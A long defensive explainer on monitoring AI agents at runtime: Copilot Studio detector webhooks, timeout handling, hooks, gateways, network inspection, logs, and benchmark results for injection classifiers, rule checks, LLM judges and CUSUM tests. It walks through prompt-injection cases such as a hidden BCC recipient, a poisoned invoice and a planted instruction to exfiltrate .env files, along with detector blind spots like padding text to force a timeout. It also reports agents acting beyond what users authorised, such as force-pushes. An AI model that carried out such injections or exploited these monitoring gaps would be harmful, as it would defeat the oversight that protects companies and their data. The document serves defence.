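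Microsoft's example contains no hostile text. The block would stop the email but wouldn't reveal why the agent added the address. The cause might be a tampered tool description or a bad line in the agent's own instructions. Investigators can use the conversation and plan identifiers to find the run, but they would still have to search for the cause. Until they fix it, the next email may include the same hidden recipient.

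### One second to answer

The detector has to answer within 1,000 milliseconds, including the network round trip, the access token check and the analysis. That is too short for a person to approve a call, and it restricts how much work a language model can do on one. The time limit also limits how much the detector slows an agent. A run with 20 tool calls waits at most 20 seconds for the detector, or 4 seconds if each answer takes 200 milliseconds.

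A system fails open if it lets an action proceed when the detector gives no answer, and fails closed if it stops the action. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and 0.1% of the checks time out:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 calls a day

If the system fails open, those 100 calls run unchecked. If it fails closed, the agents stop 100 times a day, almost always during legitimate work.

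If timeouts occur at random, failing open (allowing calls when the detector times out) adds little risk. Suppose 10 of 100,000 daily calls are hostile and 0.1% of calls time out. Failing open would let through about one hostile call every 100 days. A detector that catches 90% of hostile calls would miss about one a day, so improving its accuracy would matter far more than eliminating timeouts.

Real timeouts are unlikely to be so random. An average timeout rate of 0.1% over a year could mean a single outage of nearly nine hours, during which every call goes unchecked. An attacker may also be able to cause a timeout. Copilot Studio sends the detector the outputs of earlier tools, and longer text usually takes longer to analyse. If an attacker can pad an email until the analysis takes 1.2 seconds, every hostile call that follows could get through, even if timeouts are rare on average.

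The detector's developer can close much of this gap without Microsoft's help by having the detector stop its analysis and return a block if it hasn't finished after, say, 800 milliseconds. Copilot Studio then receives a decision in time, and padding the email no longer helps the attacker. This doesn't work when the detector is down or the network is slow, because no reply arrives in time.

If the system fails closed, blocking a tool call whenever the detector doesn't respond, longer tasks are more likely to stop partway. If each call has a 0.1% chance of timing out, a task with 10 calls has about a 1% chance of stopping partway (1 − 0.999¹⁰), and a task with 50 calls has about a 4.9% chance. Some tasks will stop after the agent has updated one record but not a second, and someone will have to fix the mismatch. An outage at the detector's provider would halt every connected agent, and an attacker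 could try to disrupt the company by overloading the detector.

*Control 1.8* recommends failing closed for agents shared by a team or an enterprise, and failing open for personal productivity agents. What an agent can do seems a better basis for this choice than how many people use it. One person's agent with access to the payments system should probably stop when the detector doesn't respond, while an agent that answers the whole company's questions about holiday dates can continue. Administrators choose the setting for an environment or a group of environments, so they may have to move agents with similar risks into the same environment or group.

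### Does the "block" setting work for late answers?

Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself on whether administrators can have a tool call blocked when the detector times out. The setup instructions include a setting for when the detector returns an error or "doesn't respond in time". By default, the agent is allowed to respond, but administrators can choose to block the query instead. According to a note a few lines later, the agent runs the tool as planned if no decision arrives within one second. The note includes no exception for administrators who chose to block.

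Like the note, the specification for developers and Microsoft's announcement of the preview state that the agent treats a late answer as "allow". The announcement doesn't mention a setting. Pangea's instructions support the other reading, because they state that when AIDR takes longer than a second, Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator has chosen.

The most likely explanation is that the statements about "allow" describe the default and nobody updated them to mention the setting. The setting's description explicitly covers late answers, and Pangea, a provider with a working integration, describes it the same way, though it may have followed Microsoft's description. The setting may instead work for errors, such as a rejected request, but have no effect when the detector doesn't answer.

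A company can test whether tool calls still run when the detector fails. It connects a spare environment to a dummy detector that answers the `validate` request promptly, so that the settings save, but waits three seconds before answering each tool check. With the setting on "block", an administrator asks an agent to perform a harmless action, such as adding a row to a test table. If the row appears, a late answer still allows the tool call. Repeating the test with an immediate error and with the dummy switched off covers the other ways a detector can fail. Until it has run this test, a company should assume that its agents fail open.

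It should also measure its own timeout rate, since the 0.1% above is only an illustration. Microsoft promised in its announcement to provide audit logs of every exchange with the external system. Administrators need to confirm that those logs record a late answer differently from a real approval, because the tool runs in both cases.

### Actions and replies that escape the check

An environment can show a working connection while its classic agents, which the detector never covers, run without any external check.

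The interface also checks only tool calls, so the external detector does not check plain-text replies before they reach the user. Suppose an employee asks a personnel agent about a colleague's leave, and the agent opens a file that also contains the colleague's salary. The detector can examine the request to open the file, which looks reasonable. If the agent then includes the salary in its answer, it makes no further tool call, so the detector cannot block the answer. Copilot Studio's built-in protections still apply.

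The detector may never receive the result of the final tool call, because Copilot Studio sends each call's output with the request to approve the next one. If that result contains a hostile web page, the page could cause the agent to give the user a false answer or a link to a fake login page without any external scan.

Long conversations create another gap because the specification doesn't define how many "recent" chat messages and tool outputs the detector receives. If someone spreads a harmful request over 40 messages, the detector might receive only the last few, each harmless on its own. A detector can use the conversation identifier to link calls and keep its own history, but this requires storing people's conversations, and the history would still lack messages that never accompanied a tool call.

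Some detectors ignore much of the data they receive. AIDR analyses only the tool's name and input values, although Copilot Studio also sends it the prompt, the chat history and the earlier results. Pangea explains that the user has already submitted the prompt to the model by the time AIDR receives the request. That is a fair reason not to filter the prompt at this stage, but AIDR should still consider the prompt when judging the tool call, because what the user asked for is the best evidence of what the call should be.

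In Microsoft's BCC example, AIDR would receive everything in the table but analyse only the tool's name and the two addresses. It could still apply a rule about permitted domains, but it could not compare the addresses with the customer lookup. The invoice attack is even harder to detect because the input to its first hostile step is a search query. A rule about sensitive data might catch a query for bank details, but a query for "supplier payment terms" looks the same whether an employee or an attacker's email prompted it.

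Zenity, another provider, says its product analyses the wider context, including the chat history, earlier outputs and the planner's reasoning. This could help it catch more attacks, though its setup guide has no figures on how many it catches. Two products connected to the same interface can therefore offer quite different protection, so a buyer should ask which fields each one analyses as well as which it receives.

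### The privacy cost

Giving a detector more context improves its decisions but also exposes more private data. Copilot Studio sends recent messages and earlier tool outputs with every tool call, though nearly all calls are harmless. In a conversation with 12 tool calls, the same messages may leave the platform 12 times. The tool outputs can include customer records, internal documents or private emails, so the detector's provider may receive information about people who have never used the agent.

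Administrators cannot choose which fields Copilot Studio sends to the detector. In its announcement, Microsoft describes the data sharing as "not customizable" and advises organisations to turn the feature on only if they are comfortable with it. Copilot Studio sends the same data even if the detector analyses only part of it. According to Pangea, AIDR logs the latest message, the conversation history and the tool inputs, but analyses only the tool inputs. Customers can set AIDR to log only metadata, which is worth doing unless investigators need the text.

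Microsoft also warns that a provider may process and store data outside the customer's region and under policies that differ from Microsoft's. Zenity offers separate endpoints for the European Union and the United States. The endpoint determines only where requests arrive, so the contract must specify where the provider keeps copies, how long it keeps them, and which of its staff and subcontractors can open them. The *Portal Walkthrough* recommends that a firm complete a privacy review and sign a data processing agreement covering prompts and tool-call metadata before it connects a provider. It also recommends that one person approve an agent for production and another grant the provider access.

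A company has more control over which agents it connects to a detector. Different environments can use different detectors, so the company could send a public product assistant's calls to an outside vendor and keep a personnel agent's calls with Defender or a detector on its own servers. Building a detector takes a lot of work, but many companies could build one that only checks email addresses against an approved list, which would send nothing to a new supplier.

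A company can disconnect a provider by changing one setting. This stops new data from reaching the provider, but the company still has to arrange for any data already stored there to be deleted.

### Preview or finished product?

Microsoft released the interface in public preview in September 2025. A customer notice reproduced by itelio gave 10 December 2025 as the date of general availability, Microsoft's term for a finished release. The feature evidently missed that date, because Microsoft's 2026 release plan later listed it for June. On 28 June, *Copilot Studio*, an independent analyst's roadmap (Sanfilippo, 2026), still described Defender's real-time monitoring of these agents as in preview.

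The release status is harder to trace after July, when Microsoft moved its Copilot Studio plans to the Microsoft 365 Roadmap and stopped maintaining the old release planner for them. In *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, published in November, Scalzi (2026) tells readers to turn on the Copilot Studio setting without warning that it is in preview, but does warn that protection for local agents is still in beta. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the connection to Defender has left preview. It does not show whether connections to other providers have too.

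Microsoft's preview terms say that preview features "aren't meant for production use", and *Control 1.8* advises financial firms not to connect third-party detectors to agents that handle customer data until general availability. Administrators should check a provider's current status in the Microsoft 365 Roadmap and their own admin center before relying on it to protect a live agent.

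## Other places to attach a detector: hooks, gateways, network traffic and logs

The webhook covers only agents that run in Copilot Studio, not coding agents on developers' laptops or agents built on Amazon's or Google's cloud. To monitor one of these other agents, a company can attach a detector to the agent itself, to a server that its tool calls pass through, to its connection with the model, or to the logs of its activity.

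### Hooks in local agents

A hook is a point in the agent's loop where the agent runs outside code before it continues. That code can inspect what the agent is doing and block it. In a guide to Defender's runtime protection, Appel explains that a hook can run a command on the computer, call a web address or query a language model. A company can therefore use hooks to attach its own detector as well as a commercial one.

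Defender uses hooks to read the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response. The hooks have an advantage over Copilot Studio's webhook, which may never deliver the result of the last tool call.

Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that fetches a project's documentation to answer a question. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to read the local .env file and post its contents to an outside address. Developers use .env files for a program's settings, which often include passwords and access keys. Defender receives the following:

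1. The developer's question, which is harmless.
2. The request to fetch the documentation page, which is also harmless.
3. The page itself, with the hidden text. Defender finds the injection here and blocks the agent before any data leaves the computer.

If Defender missed the hidden text, it could still catch the attack when the agent tries to read the file or send it. The request to read the file is weak evidence, since coding agents also open .env files for legitimate reasons. The request to post passwords to an unfamiliar address is much stronger evidence, but it may contain no hostile text, and Defender's scans mainly look for prompt injection. Microsoft says the scans also help detect dangerous actions, so Defender might still block the request. In audit mode, Defender would only record the request.

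The agent's terminal shows the developer what Defender blocked and why, according to Microsoft's setup guide. A wrong block is therefore easier to notice than with the invoice agent, which no user is watching.

Hooks don't show what a script does once the agent has started it. In *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, Pisinger treats hook protection as an extra layer that doesn't replace EDR. A hook also works only if the agent's software calls it, so a modified copy of the agent might skip the check.

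Support has grown since June, when it covered only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. By late November 2026, Appel's list also included the GitHub Copilot app, Claude Desktop in Code mode, and the GitHub Copilot and Claude Code extensions for VS Code. OpenAI's Codex, which Microsoft had promised in June, was still missing. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) names Cursor, Windsurf and Gemini CLI among the agents that Defender can discover, but Appel lists none of them as protected.

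The feature was also still in public preview and required test versions of Defender's software. Appel advises companies to use it on only a couple of test devices. Appel tested it by typing a hostile prompt into Claude Code, and Defender blocked the prompt. That confirms that the prompt hook works, but the .env attack arrives in a tool's response, so a company should also plant a harmless test injection in a file and have the agent read it.

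### Tool gateways

A tool gateway is a shared server between agents and their tools. An agent sends its tool call to the gateway, which checks the call and either refuses it or passes it on. The tool's response also goes through the gateway, which can check it too. One gateway can apply the same rules to agents built with different software, and because the check runs outside the agent, a prompt injection can't switch it off.

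Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its Agent 365 gateway calls Defender by webhook before a tool runs. According to Trent, the protection covers only Work IQ, which is Microsoft's set of MCP servers for mail, files and other Microsoft 365 data, and any of the customer's own MCP servers that it has registered. If the invoice agent sent email through Work IQ but updated supplier records through an unregistered server, Defender could block an email to a thief but couldn't check a fraudulent change to a supplier's bank account.

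An agent can be registered with Agent 365 without using the gateway. Devicebase's *(Preview) Microsoft Defender now integrates with Microsoft Agent 365* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft release note on how protection depends on the way an agent connects. Defender provides near-real-time alerts for agents connected through Microsoft's software development kit (SDK), a code library that developers build into the agent. For agents connected through the gateway, it also provides checks that can block a tool call before it runs. Microsoft's overview describes real-time protection for all agents managed by Agent 365, which is broader than the coverage in the release note or Trent's account. A company should assume the narrower coverage until it has tested each type of agent.

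*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how administrators attach a policy to the AgentCore Gateway from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The gateway then blocks any tool call that the policy's rules don't permit. A rule can combine facts that the model can't change, such as the customer's tier in a signed access token, with values that the model chose, such as the size of an order. The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always deny, so the model doesn't try to use them. AWS checks the rules mathematically for mistakes, such as a ban that cancels out a permission.

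Most such rules are ordinary access checks, which the invoice theft would pass. But AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that depend on earlier events in the same session, such as one that allows a transfer only after an approval. Rules can also use a score from Guardrails, AWS's content scanner, that measures how closely a text resembles a prompt attack. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the general release of the policies to March, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced the scanner's addition in June. In December, Netzwoche's *AWS lanciert Tools für vertrauenswürdige KI-Agenten* (2026) reported on Greenlight, another AWS service meant to keep agents within their limits.

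A session rule could stop the invoice theft by forbidding the agent to send email after it has searched the knowledge base. The rule would work no matter how the attacker worded the email. But it would also block replies to suppliers who ask about payment terms, because the agent has to search for those answers. The company could give the two jobs to separate agents, but the one that answers questions would still need both search and email.

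Google Cloud's Agent Gateway can check conversations as well as tool calls. *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* describes a scanner, Model Armor, that can screen a client's request to the agent, the agent's reply, the agent's request to an outside system, and that system's response. Model Armor could therefore catch a reply that reveals a colleague's salary, whereas Copilot Studio never sends the agent's replies to an external detector.

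Google screens conversations with clients only for agents built with its Agent Development Kit, and only when the client uses one particular streaming method. It does not screen these conversations for agents built with LangChain, a popular alternative. For outside systems, the scanner supports services that follow OpenAI's message format, MCP servers, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.

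Some MCP messages may also pass unscanned. On Google's own MCP servers, Google Cloud scans tool calls, responses and tool errors. It includes errors because a malicious tool could hide instructions in them. It doesn't scan the list of tools or the resources, which are files and data that a server offers for reading. The list contains each tool's description, so an attacker who rewrote a description would get past this scanner. That is less of a concern on Google's own servers, but anyone connecting an agent to other companies' tools should ask whether the gateway scans tool lists.

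Gateways can also host outside detectors. AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes interceptors, which run a customer's own code before the gateway calls a tool. Google is working with Broadcom to connect Broadcom's Symantec data-loss scanner to Google Cloud's gateway.

A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. AWS limits its guarantee to "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway". A coding agent that can run commands might find a database password in a file and connect to the database directly. To prevent this, a company can keep the tools' passwords on the gateway and set the tools to refuse connections from anywhere else.

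### Network inspection

Some local agents have no hooks that Defender can use. For a few of these, Defender can instead read the traffic between the agent and the model service and check it for prompt injection.

This traffic contains a lot of context, because an agent usually sends the model the whole history of the run at each step. In the .env example, the page with the hidden text would be in the next request to the model. Blocking that request would stop the attack about as early as a hook would. But the detector may have to find one hostile sentence in a very long text, and the same sentence will appear again in later requests. In audit mode, that could produce several detections of one attack.

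The agent's actions take place outside this connection. If it deletes a folder on the computer, the traffic contains only the model's instruction to delete it and, later, the result. As with hooks, the scan may miss harm that involves no hostile text.

Encryption is another obstacle. To read encrypted traffic, a security product normally presents its own certificate to the agent in place of the model service's. This fails with agents that use certificate pinning, which accept only certificates chosen by their developer. Appel reports that Defender doesn't support these agents or agents that use HTTP/3, a newer web protocol. Defender also covers only well-known model services, which may exclude an agent connected to a company's private model.

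As of late November, network inspection supported OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic and ChatGPT Desktop in Chat mode. The ready-made policy in Intune, Microsoft's device management service, turns on only hooks, so administrators have to turn on network inspection separately with a script. A company that applied only the policy would leave its OpenClaw users without either kind of check.

### Activity logs

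A log-based detector searches records of what agents have already done. Agent 365 records when someone starts an agent, when the agent calls a model and when it uses a tool. Microsoft's logs label each tool call as coming through the SDK, the gateway or an MCP server, so analysts can estimate how many recorded calls did not go through the gateway.

An alert from a log comes too late to prevent the first harmful action. The invoice agent could search the knowledge base and email the results within seconds. The security team could still disable the agent, block the sender of the incoming email and check whether other agents received it.

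Logs are better than the other methods for connecting events in different places. Shteinberg describes combining a local agent's activity with process, file, network, identity and cloud records. For example, if a coding agent starts a script, the network records may show the script contacting an unfamiliar server. Logs can also expose slow attacks. A visitor who asks a public chatbot two probing questions a day looks harmless in each session, but three weeks of records might show that all the questions came from the same IP address.

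Microsoft relies more on alerts for agents built in Foundry, its platform for developers, than for Copilot Studio agents. Its overview lists additional near-real-time alerts for both, but additional real-time protection only for Copilot Studio. *Extending Defender's AI Threat Protection to Microsoft Foundry Agents* (Villarreal, 2026) explains that the Foundry detections also reach Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM system, so analysts can compare them with other threats.

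AWS's equivalent is GuardDuty AI Protection, which Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026) described as a preview in July. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, it analyses activity records from AWS's AI services. Account owners can't change which events it collects, so an administrator can't leave some out by mistake. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* says each finding names the identity that called the model. If 500 employees share an agent that runs under one identity, the finding names that identity but may not show which employee was using the agent.

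Companies should check what their logs contain before they need them. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* lists only metrics, such as counts and timings, as the default data for gateways and tools. According to AWS, developers have to add tracing to an agent to get detailed records of its operations.

### Linking a tool call to its cause

An investigator looking into a suspicious email needs to know which agent sent it, who was using the agent and what the agent had read. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software behaves, defines common fields for this information. A trace records one request and consists of spans, one for each operation, such as a tool call. AWS uses OpenTelemetry's names for agent and tool operations, and Honeycomb notes that Claude Code can supply several of the standard fields.

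The table combines OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| What the investigator needs | Field | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent ID, name and version | Included when available |
| Conversation | Conversation ID | Included when available |
| Tool call | Tool name and call ID | Recommended |
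| Tool's inputs and result | Call arguments and call result | Only if the company opts in |
| Source of retrieved information | Data source ID | Included when applicable |
| Individual documents retrieved | Retrieved documents, with their IDs | Only if the company opts in |
| User | No field in the agent and tool spans | The company has to add it |
| Triggering email or event | Input messages contain the text, but no field identifies the trigger | Text only if the company opts in; the company has to add an ID |

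OpenTelemetry leaves instructions, inputs and outputs out of traces by default because they are often long and sensitive. The invoice agent's trace would then show a search and an email, in that order, but not the query, the recipient or the hostile invoice. For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the trace. Storing it separately lets a company restrict who can read the text without losing the evidence.

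The missing user field matters most for shared agents. TinyFish points out in a commentary that the conventions identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it to act. Agent 365's logs do include an account. On other platforms, developers should add the user's ID and the ID of the email or file that started the run.

Tool calls also need their own IDs. One of Trent's sample searches matches Defender's findings to tool calls using only the user's account. If an employee had three findings and 200 tool calls in a week, the search would return at least 600 combinations and would not show which calls Defender had flagged. Google Cloud gives each request a trace ID that follows it through the gateway, Model Armor and any other agents. An investigator can search for that ID to find Model Armor's decision on the request.

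Field names still vary. Trent's searches use `gen_ai.tool.parameters` for a tool's inputs, while OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, so a search written for one name would miss inputs logged under the other. OpenTelemetry still classes its agent conventions as in development, and Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Security teams should retest their log searches after each update.

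### Comparing the attachment points

Many companies will need several of these methods. For the invoice agent, a company can use the webhook to stop a tool call and logs to investigate it. For Claude Code, hooks can cover files and commands on a laptop, and a gateway can cover shared databases.

| Attachment point | What the detector sees | Can it stop an action? | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
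| Webhook in Copilot Studio | The planned tool call and the user's message, often with recent chat and earlier results | Yes, if it answers within one second | Plain-text replies, classic agents and possibly the last tool's result |
| Hooks in a local agent | The prompt, the pending tool call and the tool's response | Yes, in block mode | Agents without supported hooks, and what a script does after it starts |
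| Tool gateway | Tool calls and responses; Google's can also screen prompts and replies | Yes | Tools the agent reaches by another route, and message types the gateway doesn't scan |
| Network inspection | Text travelling between the agent and the model | Yes, in block mode | Agents with certificate pinning or HTTP/3, less common model services, and harmful actions without hostile text |
| Activity logs | Records from many agents and systems | Not the first action, but staff can stop later ones | Anything the logs leave out, often including the text of messages |

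## How detectors judge an agent's actions, and how well they do it

A detector receives an agent's text and tool calls and has to identify which ones are dangerous. The table applies five common detection methods to the invoice agent, and a single product can combine several of them.

| Method | What it examines | When it raises an alarm | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known addresses and patterns | A recipient's address or a piece of text | The value matches a banned entry | Misses a thief's new address at an ordinary email service |
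| Classifier trained on injected text | The incoming email or a tool's result | The text's score passes a threshold | Flags the database's harmless reply that it has updated a record |
| Written rule about permitted actions | The proposed action and the steps before it | A required condition, such as an approval, is missing | Blocks the first payment to a new supplier |
| Model that compares the action with the request | The request and the proposed action | The model concludes that nobody authorised the action | Treats a vague request as permission for something drastic |
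| Statistical test for unusual sequences | Measurements from each step of a run | The run departs too far from past runs | Flags the rush of invoices at the end of the year |

### Lists and patterns

Lists and text patterns miss anything new, as with the attacker's address in Microsoft's BCC example. Patterns can also match the wrong thing because they compare letters, not meaning. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested security rules that relied on keywords in tool names. One keyword for approvals, "ack", also matched tools for Slack, a workplace chat service. The rules also treated some read-only tools as approvals or payments. In one test, fixing these errors raised the share of successful attacks caught from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

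### Classifiers trained on injected text

A classifier is usually a small model that developers train on examples of hostile and harmless text. It scores each new text, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of these classifiers. Liu works at a university, and none of the fifteen was Liu's own.

Liu used AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack into which testers can insert prompt injections. Running the correct tool calls for 97 tasks, without any model or attack, produced 339 results known to be harmless. Liu then inserted injections, ran the same calls again and labelled every result that changed as hostile. Liu repeated the method on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

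The classifiers' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One classifier, PIGuard, gave the reply "Password updated." the maximum score of 1.00. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because each task uses several results and a single flag stops it. Horizon-Labs, a newer classifier, flagged none of the AgentDojo results and 0.7% of the τ-bench results.

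To compare detection rates fairly, Liu set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless texts. The table shows the share of injections that each of four classifiers caught. BIPIA, the third test, hides injections in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
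| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A company that chose a detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, which is a likely reason for the gap. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, but as short prompts. This did not help PIGuard detect the same instructions inside tool results, where it caught 52.1% of them, compared with 55.8% of the instructions that were not in its training data.

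A vendor's detection rate means little unless the test used text like the buyer's own. False alarms are easier to predict, because classifiers that raised many on AgentDojo also tended to raise many on τ-bench. A company can measure its own false alarms by running a classifier in audit mode on its agents' ordinary tool results.

Even Liu's detection rates are generous, because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless texts that went into the test, whereas a company has to choose one in advance. Results on fixed test sets also overstate how well detectors perform against attackers who adapt to them. Hossain and colleagues warn that researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, which may make detectors in general look more effective than they are.

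### Written rules about permitted actions

A written rule can take earlier steps into account. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five, covering destructive actions, disabling protection, payments, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. Each requires an approval, consent or confirmation before the action. In the formal language they used, the rule for destructive actions is:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

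The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier point". The formula means that whenever an agent does something destructive to an object a, someone must already have approved it.

The researchers applied the rules to recordings of past agent runs, without running any agent. Two of the eight authors work for a company, Clone Systems, but the study tested existing monitoring software, not a product of theirs. The main results were:

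- **Chained tool attacks:** the rules flagged 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) from STAC, a collection in which a series of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one.
- **AgentDojo attacks:** they flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 attacks (70.1%) that had succeeded against an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- **Harmless AgentDojo runs:** they also flagged 36 of 123 runs (29.3%).

The false alarms occurred largely because each recorded AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start. The user can't approve anything later, so a rule that flags payments without approval ends up flagging every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a simple keyword list would have made the same decisions.

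Real agents can let users approve actions. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. Rules that require approval should raise fewer false alarms with agents that do this, but the study couldn't measure how many attacks the rules would catch because the τ-bench recordings contain no attacks.

The rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and at that call in 17.7%. They missed the other 29.9%.

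A more precise rule can reduce false alarms without requiring approvals. When the researchers replaced "flag every transfer" with "flag a transfer if the payee has never appeared in the account's records", detection in the banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%, and false alarms fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6. The sample is tiny, but recordings from other models showed the same pattern. Across 700 harmless banking runs, the precise rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

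The precise rule also needs records that an attacker can't influence. The researchers tested a stricter version that counts a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made. It caught as many attacks as the original rule and raised no additional false alarms.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied another source of false alarms, data that changes after an agent reads it but before it acts. They compared several guards on a test database. A guard that blocked an action if the record had changed at all since the agent read it stopped 80% of actions that were still safe. A stricter guard, which reacted to any change in the system, stopped all of them. A rule that rechecked only the relevant facts, such as whether an approval was still in force, stopped none of them.

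That rule also prevented every unsafe action it was written to cover. But when the researchers added five hazards that it did not mention, such as an expired approval, it missed all five, because a written rule can catch only the dangers that someone has foreseen.

Rules about actions also detect little when the danger is in what a text means. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five rules to R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that includes privacy leaks, misinformation and unsafe advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

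### Models that compare an action with the request

A language model can judge meaning, so a detector can use one to check whether the user authorised an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such detector. Auto mode lets the coding agent work without asking permission for each step. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead automatically. For most others, a separate model checks whether the user's messages authorise the agent's next action.

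The check has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is yes, it reasons through the same material before making a final decision.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't lead the model to approve an action it would otherwise block, and the results because they may contain prompt injections. When Anthropic tried including both, the model did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

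This leaves out useful evidence, such as the customer lookup in the BCC example. Anthropic accepts that its model can't tell whether the agent found a value through a search or invented it. A separate scanner still checks tool results for injections and warns the agent about them.

The invoice agent has no user request to check against, so a model judging it would need the author's standing instructions instead.

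Anthropic tested the two-stage check on three sets of actions:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, from 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, if a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the model could take this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

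These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the 17% is based on about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

An outside test produced much worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (19.8%). The testers had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Some of the missed actions never reached the model, because auto mode allows them automatically. The model missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it.

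Both sets of results can be right because the tests measured different things. Anthropic's test on harmless calls measured how often auto mode interrupts ordinary work at one software company. The outside test measured how well auto mode performs when the limits of a request are unclear, which may be uncommon but is where people most need a second opinion. Both tests used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, so the results may not apply to the current version. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the feature would be on by default for several plans.

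Liu also tested two small general-purpose models as judges, giving each the user's request and a tool's result. At a 1% false alarm rate, the models caught 54% to 78% of injections in the agent tests. The best trained classifiers did better, and a small classifier is also easier to fit within Copilot Studio's one-second limit.

### Tests for unusual sequences

An agent can misbehave without taking any single step that looks alarming. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which comes from industrial quality control, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. The detector first scores each step by how unusual it is compared with healthy runs. It then updates a running sum:

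Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the score at step t, in standard deviations above the healthy average, and the sum starts at zero. At every step, the test subtracts k, which JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls the reference value, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The sum can't fall below zero, which keeps a long run of low scores from offsetting later high ones. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, h.

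Suppose k is 0.5, h is 4, and an agent's behaviour changes at the third step:

| Step | Score (z) | Score minus 0.5 | Running sum (S) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | **4.5** |

The alarm comes at step 7. A rule that flags any step scoring above 3 would not have raised an alarm, because no score exceeds 1.6. A limit of 6 would reduce false alarms but delay this alarm. If the next two scores were both 1.4, the sum would reach 6.3 at step 9.

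That delay is a serious weakness against quick attacks. The invoice theft takes one search and one email, so the data could be gone before the sum had grown much. CUSUM suits longer problems, such as an agent stuck in a loop or one that gradually makes more unusual searches.

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (August 2026), Dubey built a CUSUM (cumulative sum) monitor and tested it on recorded agent runs. The monitor predicts measurements of each step, such as its content, the tool used and the model's uncertainty, and scores the step by the prediction error. Dubey trained the monitor only on healthy runs and set the alarm limit so that a chosen share of healthy runs would exceed it.

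Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a simpler test that judges each step without adding up earlier evidence. In 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures, the monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the simpler test's when the run ended within three steps of the failure's start, and 40 points higher when at least nine steps followed.

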